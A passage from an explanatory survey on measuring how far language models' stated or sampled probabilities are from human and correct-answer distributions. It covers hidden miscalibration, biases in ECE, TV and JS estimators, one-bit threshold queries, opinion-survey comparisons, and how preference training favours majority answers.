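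The first tests used artificial data with a known field. In one test, 10,000 points fell into three clusters. The model's log-odds were correct in one cluster, too high by 1 in another and too low by 1 in the third. The errors cancelled in the pooled data, so the model looked almost calibrated, but the estimated field had a correlation of 0.95 with the true one. In other tests, the error varied across the inputs in waves. Recovery was worst when the waves were both weak and closely spaced. For the weakest waves, choosing settings by Brier score sometimes gave a correlation well below the best available, by up to 0.56.

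The main study covers 12 base models (language models not yet trained as chat assistants) with 1 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Ministral 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. One of the four datasets, HH-RLHF, contains human choices between two assistant replies. The other three, MMLU, MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, contain multiple-choice exam questions. For the exam questions, f(x) is the model's probability for its top answer and Y records whether that answer is correct, so the field covers only part of the distance between the full distributions.

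Kobalczyk and van der Schaar took two groups of inputs from each test set, those with δ̂ below −0.05 and those with δ̂ above 0.05. They computed a smoothed version of ECE for each group and compared the higher value with the value for the whole test set. The gap was at least 0.06 in 18 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset. Seven of these were on HH-RLHF, six on MMLU, three on MedMCQA and two on MMLU-Pro. The largest gap was 0.132, for Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.116 to 0.148. The gap was 0.005 or less in 13 combinations, so hidden miscalibration is common in these models but far from universal.

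The paper gives inconsistent figures for the size of the affected regions. According to the main text, the worst region contains 41% of the test examples on average in those 18 combinations, but the separate figures in the appendix average about 26%. For one Gemma model on MMLU-Pro, a gap of 0.110 comes from 0.7% of the test set, or fewer than ten questions.

A search for badly calibrated regions will also find some in pure noise. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar checked this for six combinations of model and dataset with moderate or high variation by shuffling the training and validation labels 20 times and rerunning the whole procedure. For Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF, the average gap was 0.063 with shuffled labels and 0.135 with the real ones. For the other five, the average gap with shuffled labels was between 0.000 and 0.040, compared with real gaps of 0.049 to 0.124. The real gap was larger in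 all six cases, but a gap of 0.06 is not convincing by itself. The estimated fields were fairly stable across random training seeds, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.98.

Using learned representations, the method found a region that was worse calibrated than the whole test set in 80% of the combinations, compared with 58% using the language model's raw internal representations. With the raw representations, it mostly detected general overconfidence.

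They also used the estimated field to correct the models' probabilities, which reduced the error in both the overconfident and the underconfident regions. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which use only the confidence, improved calibration over the whole test set but often worsened it for inputs that had been well calibrated. This is expected because these methods apply the same correction to any two inputs with 70% confidence, even if one probability should go up and the other down.

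The field still averages over neighbours, so it can miss errors that cancel within a neighbourhood. The study also doesn't include chat assistants or models with more than 14 billion parameters. In several families the field varied more in the larger models, but this is weak evidence about the models that most people use.

### Comparing models of different accuracy

Researchers often use ECE or the Brier score to decide which of two models is better calibrated. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, argue that differences in accuracy confound such comparisons. They start with a model that has the same confidence q in every answer and is correct a fraction a of the time:

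ECE = |a − q|  and  Brier score = q² + a(1 − 2q)

Suppose two models are always 90% confident, but one is correct 60% of the time and the other 80%. The weaker model has an ECE of 0.30 and a Brier score of 0.33, while the stronger one has an ECE of 0.10 and a Brier score of 0.17. The stronger model gets better scores even though both express the same confidence.

Yang and colleagues compared small and large models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS families. They also compared Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models using different amounts of reasoning before the answer. They measured confidence on five sets of questions in three ways: the percentage the model stated, the probability it assigned to its answer being true, and the agreement among repeated samples. Across 40 combinations of model pair and dataset, the more accurate model tended to have the lower ECE, with a correlation of −0.67 between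 the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE.

They then repeated the comparisons with three controls for accuracy:

- Instance alignment keeps only the questions that both models answered correctly or both answered incorrectly. It retained 78% of the questions in the median case.
- Distribution alignment gives the stronger model's correct answers less weight and its wrong answers more, until its weighted accuracy equals that of the weaker model.
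- Candidate alignment asks both models to judge the same pool of answers, which contains the answer of each.

In 120 comparisons by expected calibration error (ECE), the winner stayed the same under all three controls (instance, distribution and candidate alignment) in only 28.3% of cases and changed under all three in 10%. Instance and distribution alignment agreed on whether the winner changed in 79.2% of comparisons, while candidate alignment more often gave a different result. The original rankings were most stable on MMLU-Pro, where half of them stayed the same under all three controls.

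These reversals show that a ranking by ECE depends on accuracy, but not that the controlled ranking is the right one. Suppose one model is correct 80% of the time and always 80% confident, while another is correct 60% of the time and always 60% confident. Both have an ECE of 0, and users can trust either model's stated confidence. Distribution alignment reweights the stronger model's answers until only 60% are correct but leaves its confidence at 80%, which gives it an error of 0.20 and ranks it below the weaker model. Ordinary ECE measures how far a user can trust the stated confidence on a given set of questions, while the controlled versions compare how confident two models are when they succeed or fail equally often. Yang and colleagues recommend reporting the controlled scores alongside the raw ones.

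The global error also depends on accuracy when each question has a single correct answer. With two possible answers, accuracy a and constant confidence q, the global error in TV is a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q. For the two calibrated models, it is 0.32 at 80% accuracy and 0.48 at 60%, although their ordinary error is 0. This dependence is acceptable if the aim is to measure how much of the target a model has captured. But a lower global error on factual questions may reflect more knowledge, with no improvement in how the model expresses doubt.

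### The labels each error requires

The main practical advantage of ordinary calibration is that it needs only one observed answer per query. If a model gives reply A a probability of 70% at 1,000 different queries and one person answers each of them, the share who choose A has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that nobody needs to know the target at any single query.

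One answer reveals very little about the local error. If the belief is 50/50, its total variation distance from a single observed answer is 0.5 whichever answer the person gives, and whether the true target is 50/50 or 99/1. Luo and colleagues therefore call individual calibration impossible to measure without assumptions about the true distribution. Few datasets have as many votes per text as ChaosNLI. Questions with one known correct answer need only one label, because that label is the whole target. The neighbourhood methods also work with one label per input, but only if similar inputs have similar errors.

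Ordinary calibration is also a fairer standard for a model that lacks information. If nothing in the input distinguishes the query with a target of 0.9 from the one with a target of 0.1, 50/50 is the best forecast available, and ordinary calibration doesn't penalize the model for giving it. A local error of 0 would require information the model can't have. Ordinary calibration is the relevant property for a person who sees only the stated 70% and must decide whether to rely on it. But it doesn't distinguish among the 70% cases, so a developer who wants to find the queries where the belief is most wrong needs the distance between belief and target at each query.

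## How is the error estimated from samples?

The definitions of local and global error assume that both distributions are known. In practice, researchers have only samples of answers from the model and from people, so they use the observed shares in place of the true probabilities. The result, called a plug-in estimate, is easy to compute, but with few answers it is too high on average and can be large even when the model has no error.

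### From answers to an estimate

The calculation has four steps:

1. Obtain the model's belief at a query, either from token probabilities or from sampled answers grouped by meaning.
2. Obtain the target from people's votes or from the oracle's answers, using the same groups.
3. Compute TV or JS between the two sets of shares.
4. Repeat this for every query and average the results.

In the last step, a simple average of the local errors is correct only if the queries are a random sample from µ. Otherwise the average must be weighted.

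Suppose the assistant with the two replies picks A four times out of five, while two out of five people pick A. The plug-in estimate compares 80/20 with 40/60, which gives a TV of 0.40 and a JS of 0.125 bits. The true distributions in that example were 70/30 and 50/50, with a TV of 0.20 and a JS of 0.030 bits. This sample is unlucky, but the average estimate over all possible samples of this size is also too high, at 0.29 for TV and 0.127 bits for JS.

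Grouping answers by meaning can also add errors. If it separates the model's "Paris" from people's "It's Paris", the estimated distance is 1 although all the answers mean the same thing. The estimate can also miss a real disagreement if two different answers are put into one group.

### Why the estimate is too high

A distance can't be negative, so chance differences between two samples don't cancel out as positive and negative errors do. For example, if the belief and the target are both 50/50, the true distance is 0, but five draws from each give the same split only about 25% of the time. Every other outcome gives a positive estimate. On average, the estimated JS is 0.091 bits and the estimated TV is 0.246, which is more than the true TV between 70/30 and 50/50.

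The bias shrinks with more draws, but it shrinks much faster for JS than for TV:

| Draws from each distribution | Average estimated TV | Average estimated JS (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.246 | 0.091 |
| 10 | 0.176 | 0.039 |
| 20 | 0.125 | 0.019 |
| 50 | 0.080 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 0.056 | 0.004 |

The true value is 0 in every row. Doubling the number of draws roughly halves the bias in JS, while halving the bias in TV takes four times as many draws.

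Adding more queries narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove the bias in the estimate. With 100 queries of this kind and five draws from each distribution, the estimated global error in JS averages 0.091 bits, with a standard error of about 0.013. A 95% interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.12 and exclude the true value of 0.

An approximate formula for the bias in JS follows from writing it in terms of entropy, H:

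JS(π, p) = H(m) − ½ H(π) − ½ H(p)

where m is again the average of the two distributions. Small samples tend to look less spread out than the distributions they come from. With n draws and k possible answers, the plug-in entropy is too low by about (k − 1)/(2n) nats. If the belief and the target are identical, the estimate of m rests on all 2n draws, so its entropy is too low by only (k − 1)/(4n). The difference is the bias in JS:

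bias ≈ (k − 1)/(2n) − (k − 1)/(4n) = (k − 1)/(4n) nats

For two answers and five draws, the formula gives 0.05 nats, or 0.072 bits. The exact value is 0.091 bits, so the formula underestimates it for such small samples, but at 20 draws it is within about 5%. The bias grows with the number of possible answers. With five equally likely answers and five draws from each side, the average estimate is 0.37 bits, although the true distance is 0.

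The approximate bias halves if only one side needs sampling, as when researchers read the belief from token probabilities and estimate only the target from votes. Even then, a perfect model has an average estimated TV of 0.04 when 100 people vote on a query that splits the population evenly.

The problem is much smaller for questions with one known answer. TV is then the probability that the model answers wrongly, and the share of wrong answers in a sample is an unbiased estimate of it. The JS estimate is still slightly biased. For a model that is right half of the time, the true JS is 0.311 bits, but the estimate from five sampled answers averages 0.341.

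The bias is worst when an algorithm picks the query with the largest estimate. Suppose ten candidate queries all have a true error of 0 because both distributions are 50/50. With five draws from each distribution, the largest of the ten independent estimates averages about 0.35 bits, nearly four times the average of a single estimate. With fifteen candidates, the largest averages about 0.40 bits. The highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high by chance, an effect called the winner's curse.

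Noise also affects which query has the largest estimated error. Suppose nine of the ten candidates have no error, while on the tenth the model's belief is 70/30 and the target is 30/70, a TV of 0.40. With five draws from each distribution and ties broken at random, the tenth has the largest estimated JS only about 30% of the time, compared with 10% for picking a query at random.

### Ways to correct the estimate

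The simplest remedy is to draw more answers, which reduces both the bias and the noise. Extra answers from a model cost little, but votes from people are expensive, so many studies have to correct for small samples instead.

One correction subtracts the approximate bias, (k − 1)/(4n) nats, from each estimate. In the example with five draws from two 50/50 distributions, this lowers the average from 0.091 to 0.019 bits. However, about 64% of the corrected estimates are negative, which is impossible for a true distance. Setting these to 0 raises the average to 0.052 bits. The correction also doesn't help choose queries if all the candidates have the same number of draws and possible answers, because subtracting the same amount from every estimate leaves their order unchanged.

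A permutation baseline measures how large the estimate would be if the belief and the target were the same. Suppose the model answers A five times, while people answer A twice and B three times. The estimated JS is 0.396 bits. To compute the baseline, a researcher pools the ten answers, splits them at random into two sets of five, recomputes the JS, and repeats this many times. The average over all possible splits is 0.095 bits, which is the JS expected from sampling alone. One split in six gives 0.396 bits or more, so the estimate is only weak evidence that the belief and the target differ.

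To avoid the winner's curse, which needs a separate remedy, a researcher can draw new answers for the query with the largest estimate and report the new estimate instead. In the example with ten error-free candidates, the new estimate averages 0.091 bits instead of 0.35. It still has the ordinary bias, and the chosen query may not be the one with the largest true error, but the selection no longer inflates the reported error.

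No correction can remove the bias completely for every pair of distributions. With a fixed number of draws, the average of any estimate is a polynomial in the true probabilities, and neither TV nor JS is a polynomial. The squared difference is one, so it does have an unbiased estimate. If q̂ and p̂ are the observed shares choosing A, each from n draws, the estimate is

(q̂ − p̂)² − q̂(1 − q̂)/(n − 1) − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

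The subtracted terms are the squared difference that sampling noise adds on average. Individual estimates can again be negative, but they average to the true value over many queries. A researcher with only a few votes per query may therefore prefer to report the mean squared error, although it is harder to interpret than TV.

A confidence interval shows how precise a global estimate is. A common way to compute one is the bootstrap, which resamples the queries with replacement, recomputes the average each time and takes the range of the middle 95% of results. This interval captures variation between queries but not bias in the estimate, so a study with few draws per query also needs a bias correction or a baseline.

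### The two estimators of Li and colleagues

Li and colleagues estimate the local error in one way to choose a clarification question and in another way to score the model's answers.

The assistant first generates candidate questions. For each candidate, it simulates five replies from the user, based on the ambiguous request and the conversation so far. The second model, which acts as the oracle, also replies as the user and then groups all the replies by meaning. The proportion of the assistant's replies in each group gives the belief, and the proportion of the second model's replies in each group gives the target. The JS between these two distributions is the estimated local error. The assistant asks the candidate question with the largest estimated error.

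Grouping both sets of replies together is sensible because it keeps "Paris" and "It's Paris" from counting as different answers. But five replies are a small sample for picking the candidate with the largest error. Li and colleagues don't give the number of replies from the second model. If it is also five, the figures for two 50/50 distributions suggest how much of an estimate could be noise. The candidate sets that worked best had about 10 questions for Qwen2.5-7B and about 15 for LLaMA3-8B, so the largest estimate could average 0.35 to 0.40 bits even if every candidate had an error of 0. In the paper's example about the Indian minister, the estimates for six candidates run from 0.088 to 0.998. The lowest is about what noise alone would produce, but the highest almost certainly reflects a real error, since two such 50/50 samples reach a JS of 1 in only 2 of 1,024 cases.

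To score free-text answers, they use the same five grouped answers and grades from 0 to 4 as for their error rate. This gives a distribution over grades instead of answers. The target is a fixed set of reference weights, which they obtain by dividing each grade by 10:

| Grade | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference weight | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The error is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions. A model gets an error of 0 if it matches the target, which means earning the top grade only 40% of the time and spreading its other answers over grades 1 to 3. A model whose every answer earns the top grade gets an error of about 0.40 bits. Five answers with grades 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2 get about 0.06 bits, a much better score than five perfect answers would get.

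The formula separates very bad answers from good ones. If every answer earns a grade of 0, the error is 1 bit, its maximum. It falls to 0.76, 0.61, 0.49 and 0.40 bits as the grade shared by all answers rises from 1 to 4. But once most answers are good, further improvement can raise the error. The paper reports a mean calibration error of 0.373 for its own method after five turns on TruthfulQA, which is lower than a perfect model could score under the printed formula.

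The division by 10 also keeps the published error rate from falling below 0.6. Dividing each grade by 4 would fix the error rate, because a perfect answer would then count as fully correct, but the reference weights would add up to 2.5 instead of 1. A target with all its probability on grade 4 would work, and would give a perfect model an error of 0. The paper links to its code but doesn't state that the experiments depart from the printed formulas. Until the scaling is clear, the paper's absolute error values for free-text answers are hard to interpret, and so are comparisons between good models.

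For the puzzles in an earlier experiment, Li and colleagues sampled eight answers per query and found that using between 5 and 20 did not affect the comparisons between models. This suggests that the ranking of the models is reliable, but the estimated size of their errors could still be biased.

### Binned calibration error

Estimates of ordinary calibration error have a similar bias. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, give the usual formula for N cases and M bins:

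ECE_M = Σ_m | (1/N) Σ_{i in bin m} (Y_i − S_i) |

Here S_i is the model's probability that the answer is correct, and Y_i is 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers fall in the bin from 70% to 80%, with an average confidence of 75%, and 130 of them are correct. The model's probabilities imply 150 correct answers, so this bin adds (150 − 130)/1,000, or 0.02, to the ECE.

Wide bins can hide errors. If a model is right 52% of the time when its confidence is 62%, and 78% of the time when its confidence is 68%, it is off by 10 percentage points in both cases. If the two cases are equally common and share a bin from 60% to 70%, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 65%, and the estimated error is 0. Splitting the bin at 65% reveals the full error of 0.10.

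Narrow bins contain few cases, so their accuracies are noisy, and the absolute values turn this noise into apparent error. For a perfectly calibrated model with 1,000 answers and confidences spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the average ECE is about 0.03 with ten equally full bins and about 0.10 with a hundred. The bin count alone can make the same model look well or badly calibrated, so two published values are comparable only if they were computed with similar bins and numbers of cases.

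Plaud and colleagues cite a bound that expresses this trade-off. If the true accuracy changes smoothly with confidence, the mean squared error of the estimate is at most a constant times

M/N + 1/M²

The M/N term reflects noise, and the 1/M² term reflects cancellation within bins. The bound is smallest when the number of bins, M, grows with the cube root of the number of cases, N. The tests on language models use the cube root itself, which gives 10 bins for 1,000 cases and 20 for 8,000.

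### Confidence from sampled answers

Binned ECE needs a confidence for each answer, but many commercial models don't provide access to their token probabilities, and a free-text answer has no fixed list of options. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore samples many answers to each question and uses a language model to group them by meaning. The tested model's final answer is the meaning shared by the largest group, and its confidence is that group's share of the samples.

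This confidence also has a winner's curse: it tends to be too high when the same draws are used to choose the answer and measure its share. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%. In five draws, the more frequent answer has an average share of 70%, because chance sometimes raises the first answer's share above 60% and sometimes puts the second answer in the majority. Wang and colleagues compare this same-sample estimate with a held-out estimate, which uses one set of draws to choose the answer and a separate set to measure how often the model gives it.

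In the 60/40 example, a majority vote over five draws selects the less common answer about 32% of the time. The held-out estimate therefore averages 54%, below the more common answer's 60% probability. It is still unbiased for the chosen answer, because 54% is the correct average probability of the answers chosen this way. Which estimate is better depends on whether the aim is to describe the chosen answer or the model's most likely one.

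Both estimates approach the probability of the most likely answer as the number of draws grows. Wang and colleagues prove this and derive the gap between the estimates when the two most likely answers have nearly equal probabilities. If the model is overconfident on such questions, the held-out ECE is lower than the same-sample ECE by an amount inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws.

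However, the lower ECE is not always more accurate. According to the theory, with 50 draws, the held-out ECE is closer to the value that unlimited draws would give when the probabilities of the two most likely answers differ by less than about 0.09. When they differ by 0.09 to roughly 0.20, the held-out ECE is still lower but less accurate. For larger differences, the two ECEs are almost the same.

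The experiments used 50 answers per question from five commercial models. The questions came from SimpleQA (short factual questions), PopQA (questions about mostly obscure people and things) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects). Wang and colleagues computed the same-sample confidence from all 50 answers. For the held-out confidence, they split the answers into halves of 25 and averaged over ten random splits. They also asked the models to state a percentage. The table gives some of the results, all with ten bins:

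| Model and questions | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, same-sample | ECE, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, SimpleQA | 0.336 | 0.515 | 0.198 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, SimpleQA | 0.482 | 0.203 | 0.353 | 0.345 |
| GPT-5.4, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.101 | 0.680 | 0.470 | 0.452 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.205 | 0.456 | 0.457 | 0.440 |
| Mistral Large, PopQA | 0.389 | 0.472 | 0.480 | 0.474 |

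The held-out ECE was lower than the same-sample ECE in all 15 combinations of model and question set, and it was the lowest of the three in 12. But the two sampling estimates differed by only 0.006 to 0.020, while the errors ranged from 0.17 to 0.69, so with 50 draws the choice between them matters little for a whole benchmark. It matters more when a question's two most likely answers are nearly tied, because the gap on those questions was about 0.05. In a bootstrap over questions, the gap for the whole benchmark was clearly above 0 in 11 of the 15 combinations. The other four were all on PopQA, where this test used only 466 questions.

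When Wang and colleagues increased the number of draws from 10 to 50, the same-sample ECE fell toward the common limit and the held-out ECE rose toward it. A researcher can compute both from the same answers, and a large gap between them indicates that more draws are needed.

The stated percentage gave the lowest ECE in three combinations, two of them with Claude Opus 4.6. On SimpleQA, that model's average same-sample confidence was 0.835, although only 48% of its answers were correct. It often repeated the same wrong answer, which repeated sampling can't distinguish from knowledge. A low stated percentage was closer to its accuracy.

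These results also depend on how GPT-5.4 grouped the answers of all five models, including its own. If it tended to separate equivalent answers, the measured confidence would be lower, and the ECE would understate the error of an overconfident model.

### One threshold question per case

Plaud and colleagues estimate calibration error by finding out only whether the model's probability in each case is above a threshold they choose. They do not need to read or sample the probabilities.

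Some language model services let users add a number to the score of a token they choose before the model picks its output. Suppose a prompt allows only "true" and "false", and the model always outputs the one with the higher score. Normally it outputs "true" if its probability for "true" is at least 50%. If the user subtracts about 1.39, the log-odds of 80%, from the score of "true", the model outputs "true" only if its original probability was at least 80%. Each request gives one bit of information about the hidden probability.

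Repeating this with different thresholds would reveal the probability itself, but at the cost of several requests per case. Plaud and colleagues make only one request per case. They divide the cases at random into groups and use a different threshold for each group. A probability falls in the bin from 70% to 80% if it is above 70% but not above 80%, so subtracting the results at one threshold from those at the other isolates the bin. With Q_t equal to 1 if the probability is at least t and 0 if not, the estimated contribution of a bin from s to t is

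Δ̂ = average of (Y − a) · Q_s in the group with threshold s − average of (Y − a) · Q_t in the group with threshold t

where a is the midpoint of the bin, which replaces the unknown probabilities inside it. The estimated calibration error is the sum of the absolute values of these contributions. A negative contribution means that the model is overconfident in that bin, and a positive one means that it is underconfident.

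This saves requests but needs many more cases, because each threshold uses only a fraction of the data and the noise adds up across bins. The bound on the mean squared error becomes proportional to M³/N + 1/M², so the best number of bins grows only with the fifth root of N. Reducing the bound tenfold takes about 316 times as many cases, compared with about 32 times as many when the probabilities are visible. Simulations matched these rates closely, but Plaud and colleagues haven't proved that no better one-bit estimator exists.

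They tested the method on four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 families. Because the weights were open, they could compute the ECE from the full probabilities and use it as a reference for each estimate. They used yes/no questions from BoolQ and four-option questions from MMLU, each of which they turned into four true/false questions. With one request per case, the one-bit estimate was much closer to the reference than an estimate from stated confidence. A method that reconstructs the hidden probabilities needed about four to five requests per case to match the one-bit estimate. The reference is a binned estimate with its own bias, so agreement with it doesn't show that either value equals the true calibration error.

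The same kind of request can estimate the Brier score without bias. For each case, the researcher draws a threshold T uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If the statement is true, the case scores 2(1 − T) when the model's probability is below T, and 0 otherwise. If the statement is false, the case scores 2T when the probability is at least T, and 0 otherwise. A case's average score over all thresholds equals the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The random thresholds add at most 1/(3N) to the variance of the average score over N cases.

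An unbiased Brier score is useful for comparing two models' local errors when each query has only one label. The Brier score is the mean squared local error plus an irreducible loss. This loss is the same for two models tested on the same queries, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If the labels are random draws from the target, the result is an unbiased estimate of the difference between the models' mean squared local errors. It shows which model is closer to the target on average, but not how close either one is or which queries have the largest errors.

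Plaud and colleagues also used one-bit requests to choose the constant for temperature scaling. With one request for each of 1,024 fitting questions, they achieved over 98% of the improvement that temperature scaling gives when the probabilities are visible. The methods only work for questions with two possible answers, and they require a service that lets users adjust token scores. For free-text answers, researchers still have to sample answers and group them, or share information among similar queries, as kernel estimates do.

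## How far are language models from human preference distributions?

Opinion surveys are well suited to measuring this distance because hundreds or thousands of people answer each question, so the target distribution has little sampling noise. Two 2023 datasets, OpinionQA (American surveys) and GlobalOpinionQA (surveys from many countries), made such comparisons common, and newer studies still use their questions. In recent tests, when a leading model states percentages, its estimates are about half as far from the human distribution as a uniform guess is. When smaller chat models answer as if they were respondents, their answers are often further from the human distribution than a uniform guess is.

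### Distances on opinion surveys

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared models with Americans' answers to 59 four-option questions about the economy from a 2019 Pew Research Center survey. The comparison covered all respondents and six groups, such as Democrats, Protestants and people with high incomes. When Claude Opus 4.6 stated the distribution as percentages, its average total variation distance (TV) from people's answers was 0.142, compared with 0.271 for a uniform guess. Three smaller open-weight chat models had distances between 0.185 and 0.285.

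The uniform guess is an important comparison because it matches some targets closely. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely one open-weight model's stated percentages matched residents' answers to the World Values Survey. Mongolia came second, although the model had been trained on almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers are spread nearly evenly over the options, so a uniform guess scores well even without any information about Mongolia.

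Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, therefore score models by how much of the uniform guess's distance they remove:

S = 100 · ( 1 − TV(model, people) / TV(uniform, people) )

In practice they average the denominator over each dataset, because it would be 0 for a question on which people split evenly. A score of 100 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than the uniform guess. They tested 45 models on 20 datasets of surveys, psychological tests, moral dilemmas and economic choices. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0. On this scale, Claude Opus 4.6 would score about 48 based on the distances above, and GPT-4 would score about 37 based on the distances Meister and colleagues reported for its stated percentages. These scores come from different questions, so they are only weak evidence of progress.

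SimBench scores varied widely between kinds of question. Models did best on opinions and self-descriptions, and worse on risky choices and moral dilemmas. Even the leading models often scored below 0 on questions about manipulativeness, belief in conspiracies and how funny jokes are.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) reports the smallest distances for current models. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 had an average total variation distance of about 0.06 on 400 combinations of a population group and a survey question, and 0.03 to 0.04 on 1,000 combinations with new questions. The prompt included the whole country's answers, so the models only had to predict how a group differs from its country. Copying the country's answers gave distances of 0.072 and 0.056 on larger sets of the same two kinds. Imam's company sells a simulation product based on a competing model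 and hasn't released the model or its training data.

Imam also compared that model with a simple statistical one on 278 questions. Its average TV was 12% lower, but it was closer to the human distribution on only 168 of the questions. So a model with a lower global error can still be worse on about two questions in five.

### Stating a distribution and answering from it

The advantage of stated percentages that Meister and colleagues found in 2024 persists in newer models. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared four models with about 14,700 Americans on ten questions, and with about 91,800 people from 63 countries on sixteen. They gave the models demographic profiles of real respondents and asked for either one answer or a probability for each option. Claude Sonnet 4.6's Jensen–Shannon divergence from the American answers fell from 0.082 with single answers to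 0.017 with probabilities. On the international questions, it fell from 0.274 to 0.037.

Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, found the same with GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model. Their targets were the answers to 84 policy questions from about 60,000 Americans, divided into 20 groups. They used the earth mover's distance, which measures how far probability must move along an ordered scale. Mistaking "agree" for "strongly agree" therefore adds less error than mistaking it for "strongly disagree", whereas TV counts both mistakes equally. The stated distribution was closer to the target than the single answers were in 1,299 of 1,680 combinations of group and question. The single answers varied much less than people's answers did.

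A language model can also match the whole population well and still make large errors for groups within it. In Chen and colleagues' American data, political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers.

The stated distribution may also differ from what the model would answer. Liu and colleagues asked three open-weight models to predict the opinions of particular countries. On 37% of the questions, the option with the highest stated percentage did not have the highest token probability. The token probabilities were also far too concentrated. On a scale where 0 means all the probability is on one option and 1 means an even spread, people's answers averaged 0.77, the stated percentages 0.83 to 0.87, and the token probabilities only 0.17 to 0.51.

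Liu and colleagues then combined the two readings into a weighted average. Across six models and three datasets, this raised the share of questions with the same top answer as the token probabilities from 71.6% to 95.6%, but it also raised the average TV from people from 0.288 to 0.338. The weighted average therefore describes the model's own answers better and the population slightly worse. It makes sense for someone who wants to know how a deployed assistant will answer, but a pollster who only wants a forecast has no reason to use it.

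### Why preference training can favour the majority

Suppose 60% of people prefer reply A to reply B. A model that always gives A pleases a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. A model that gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time pleases them only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Training that rewards a model for pleasing people therefore pushes it towards always giving A.

Most preference training limits this push with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If β is the strength of the penalty, r the reward and π₀ the starting model, the best policy satisfies

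π(A) / π(B) = [ π₀(A) / π₀(B) ] · exp( ( r(A) − r(B) ) / β )

A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to every vote gives a reward difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. It has no local error, because it predicts exactly 60/40. But the policy trained on its rewards multiplies the starting odds of A by 1.5^(1/β). If the policy starts at 50/50 and β is 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the policy gives A 98.3% of the time. Its total variation distance from the population rises from 0.10 to 0.38. From that starting point, the policy matches the population only if β is 1.

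Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model, but it has the same optimum as training with one. If the training data contain only the majority's choice for each pair, a larger reward difference always fits better, so longer training keeps pushing the policy towards a 100/0 split in favour of the majority's choice.

Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning improved the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed, but the benefit shrank almost linearly as disagreement grew. It disappeared at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, which for two answers means a split of about 76/24. On more evenly divided questions, such as those with a 60/40 split, tuning made the score worse. However, they measured the base models' beliefs from token probabilities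 and the tuned models' beliefs from stated percentages, so part of the gap could come from the difference in method.

Grief-Albert and colleagues used both kinds of reading on both kinds of model. For sampled answers, the models replied to each survey question in free text, and another language model sorted the replies into the survey's options. The table gives the average TV from people, for which the uniform guess scores 0.271:

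| Model | Base, sampled answers | Chat version, sampled answers | Base, stated percentages | Chat version, stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo-3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo-3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The chat versions gave much less accurate samples in all three pairs, even though Grief-Albert and colleagues sampled them at a raised temperature to increase variety. The percentages these models stated were more accurate in two pairs and slightly less accurate in the third. Chat training seems to leave the models' information about public opinion intact while narrowing the range of opinions they express. But chat training has several stages, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training.

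### Group Distributional Preference Optimization

Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) do isolate it in *No Preference Left Behind*. They used GlobalOpinionQA questions with answer shares for the United States (469 questions), Pakistan (219) and South Africa (162). GPT-3.5 rephrased the questions and wrote a reply expressing each possible answer. In the training pairs, replies expressing each answer were preferred in proportion to that answer's share in the country, and the rejected replies expressed other answers drawn at random.

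They used two small, old models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B. Each model first outputs a token for one of six positions, such as "very bad job", and then writes a reply that should express it. Yao and colleagues call this position a belief. The probability of a reply y to a question x is therefore a sum over the positions b:

p(y|x) = Σ p(b|x) · p(y|b, x)

The probabilities of the first token, p(b|x), give the model's belief in the sense used here, and the country's answer shares are the target.

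Their own method, Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), trains the two factors separately. The first part of the loss is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the token probabilities and the country's answer shares and the usual loss for predicting the text of the position. The second part is the DPO loss for the reply, given the position. If the position is "very bad job", for example, the model learns to prefer a critical reply to an approving one. Because the input includes the position, critics and supporters no longer provide contradictory labels for the same input.

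Yao and colleagues report the average Jensen–Shannon distance from the target. DPO and GDPO both start from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, which means training on examples of preferred replies:

| Model and country | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, United States | 0.261 | 0.385 | 0.188 |
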